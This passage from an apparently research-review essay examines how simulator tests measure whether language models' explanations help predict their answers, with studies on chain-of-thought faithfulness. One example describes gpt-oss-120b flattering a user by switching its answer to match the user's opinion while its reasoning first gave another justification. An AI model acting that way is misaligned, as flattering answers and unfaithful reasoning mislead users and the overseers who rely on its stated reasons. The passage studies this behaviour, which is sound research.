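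These figures imply that the sparse autoencoder improved scores by about 11.6 points with neutral names. With the real names visible, its gain was a few points at most. Most of the larger gain could therefore have come from helping the simulator work out the real names, although the comparison can't prove this.

Hiding the category names in the explanations wouldn't solve the problem, because related words such as "surgical" would still identify them. Giving every simulator the key to the names wouldn't help either, because the simulator could then classify the texts itself, as in the original test. The researchers recommend including the made-up explanation in any test with neutral names, to show how high a score leakage alone can produce. They also recommend new or difficult tasks that a language model can't solve from what it already knows.

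### Warning the simulator that the model makes mistakes

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) used simulators to test the reasoning a language model writes before it answers. A simulator reads a question, the model's reasoning and its answer, then predicts the model's answer to an altered question.

Their prompt states that "the LLM's accuracy on this data is imperfect". It tells the simulator that predicting the correct answer will not work, even if the question seems simple, and to focus instead on how the model seems to understand the topic. This is more specific than the instruction tested with Qwen because it names the strategy to avoid.

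Hase and Potts don't report testing the prompt without the warning, so the warning's effect is unknown. They compared a simulator given the model's reasoning with one given only its answer, but both received the warning.

The researchers also chose items in a way that discouraged the simulator from giving its own answer. For one set of tests, a language model wrote altered questions, and the researchers looked for conflict items, on which the simulator and the model being tested gave different answers. If the selection worked every time, a simulator that gave its own answer would score zero.

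But every question had two possible answers, so a simulator that always chose the opposite of its own answer would score 100%. The warning could even encourage this strategy. Mixing conflict items with other items would keep it from working.

The simulator that saw only the model's answer provides a partial check. It received the same warning and questions, so any advantage of the simulator that saw the reasoning must come from the reasoning. Before any training, that advantage was 1.5 percentage points on two of the datasets. The task in one was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and in the other, whether a stated reason justifies a claim.

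### When reasoning contains what the simulator needs

In a second set of tests, Hase and Potts added a misleading cue to the original question, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured one of the answers. The altered question was the same but without the cue. To predict the model's answer to the altered question, the simulator had to work out whether the cue had changed the model's answer to the original.

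On the dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator at first detected only 12% of the cases in which the cue had changed gpt-oss-120b's answer. The researchers then trained the model to write reasoning that let the simulator predict its answers. After this training, the simulator detected 87% of these cases and wrongly reported an influence in fewer than 3% of the others. The simulator that saw only the model's answers hardly improved, so the improvement came from the reasoning.

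In one example, a user asked whether it was morally unacceptable for a woman to have eaten a doughnut her husband was saving, and added that they thought the answer was no. The model answered "no", although it answered "yes" when the user gave no opinion. Before training, the model mentioned the user's view in its reasoning but justified the answer by calling the matter minor. After training, it first argued for "yes" and then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective."

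The simulator could copy the answer to the altered question straight from this reasoning. But unlike the key to the neutral names, the reasoning contained a fact about the model, which was what it would have answered without the user's opinion. The result shows that a simulator can use an explanation well when it contains the relevant information. The gains in other tests may therefore be small partly because the explanations lacked that information.

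A model's reasoning may not cover the information that turns out to be relevant. In a variation, the researchers put the cue in the altered question instead, so the model produced its reasoning without seeing the cue. If the reasoning explained how the model would treat a comment marking the correct answer, but the altered question quoted a professor, it didn't help the simulator. Hase and Potts suggest that this problem may also explain why training helped less with altered questions written by a language model, which differed from the originals in many ways. On those questions, the advantage from reading the reasoning grew only from 1.5 points to 2.4 on one dataset and 3 on the other.

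### Simulators that can decline to answer

Hong and Roth's study of 28 volunteers also used two language models, GPT-3.5 and the stronger GPT-4.1, as simulators, which they call judges. Each judge predicted a model's answers to yes/no follow-up questions, first without the model's explanation of its original answer and then with it.

On average, explanations raised the weaker judge's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and the stronger judge's by about 15. The volunteers gained only two points. But the judges, unlike the volunteers, could decline to guess, which Hong and Roth counted as a wrong answer. A judge could therefore improve its score just by guessing more often.

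The table shows the two effects separately for the weaker judge when it predicted GPT-4. Each cell gives the percentage without GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning, then with it.

| How the follow-up was made | Judge made a guess | Correct when it guessed | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated by GPT-3.5 | 44 → 77 | 81 → 85 | 36 → 66 |
| Generated by GPT-4 | 57 → 91 | 84 → 88 | 48 → 81 |
| Generated by Llama 3.3 | 55 → 88 | 84 → 87 | 46 → 76 |
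| An assumption reversed | 41 → 76 | 83 → 84 | 34 → 65 |
| Background facts added | 67 → 95 | 89 → 86 | 60 → 82 |

In the first row, the judge's overall accuracy rose by 30 points. If the judge had guessed more often but no more accurately, the rise would still have been about 27 points. In the last row, its guesses became slightly less accurate, yet overall accuracy rose by more than 20 points.

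To compare the judge with the volunteers, we can assume it had been forced to answer every question and had been right on half of those it declined. Its gains in these five rows would then have been 8 to 16 points, which is still more than the volunteers gained but far less than the published figures. The gains would be even smaller if the judge's own opinions would have matched the model on more than half of the questions it declined.

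The judge's greater willingness to guess has some value. An explanation may give the judge a good reason to make a prediction, and the judge's guesses remained accurate even though it made many more of them. But Hong and Roth could have shown this more clearly by making the judges answer every question and report their confidence, as the volunteers did.

### Repeating the model's earlier answer

A simulator that has seen the model's answer to the original question can also copy that answer, without understanding the model or giving its own opinion. Hong and Roth measured how often the judges did this. When GPT-4's explanations were available, the stronger judge repeated GPT-4's original answer 2 to 10 percentage points less often on every type of follow-up.

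The decrease was much larger when GPT-4's original answer was wrong and a language model had written the follow-up. In those cases, both judges repeated the answer 20 to 30 points less often. Hong and Roth take this as a sign that explanations help correct the model's initial mistakes.

In a simulation test, however, the judge is supposed to predict GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. If GPT-4 gets the original question wrong, it may well make the same mistake on the follow-up, in which case the judge should repeat that answer. A judge that moves away from a wrong answer may be using the explanation to predict GPT-4, or it may be correcting the mistake and giving its own answer. To tell these apart, the researchers would need to report how often the judge's new predictions matched GPT-4's answers to those follow-ups.

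### Whether a model's own explanations help

Research from 2026 gives conflicting answers on whether a language model's explanations of itself help to predict its behaviour. Mayne and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that they do. Hong and Roth report large gains for their judges. Hase and Potts found an advantage of only 1.5 points before training on the two datasets described above. On MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions, training the model to explain itself better brought no improvement on the altered questions written by a language model.

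Part of the conflict comes from how the studies measured the gain. Hong and Roth penalised their judges for declining to answer, which made the scores without explanations very low. Hase and Potts required an answer every time. They also looked for questions on which the simulator and the model disagreed, whereas Hong and Roth did not select their follow-ups for disagreement.

How much an explanation helps also depends on the question. A statement that the model is deferring to the user is enough to predict what it would answer if the user had given no opinion, but a reason for one answer about camping may not help much in predicting the model's answer to a differently worded question. There is probably no single figure for how much a model's explanations help, so a study should state which kinds of altered question its result covers.

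### How closely simulators match people

A simulator can show which explanations help people only if it responds to explanations as people do. The evidence that simulators do this is mixed. *ConSim* cites earlier work in which conclusions from simulators tended to agree with those from human studies, but concedes that there is no proof that people would rank its explanation methods in the same order.

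Hong and Roth compared the judge's predictions with their volunteers' predictions on the same questions. The two matched 60% of the time without explanations and 59% with them. On yes/no questions, two people who each chose at random would agree about half the time. With agreement this low, the judges' gains can't stand in for gains by people, even if the scoring problems are fixed. Researchers can still use simulators to find faults in a test before they recruit anyone, for instance by checking how high a simulator scores when it is given no information about the model.
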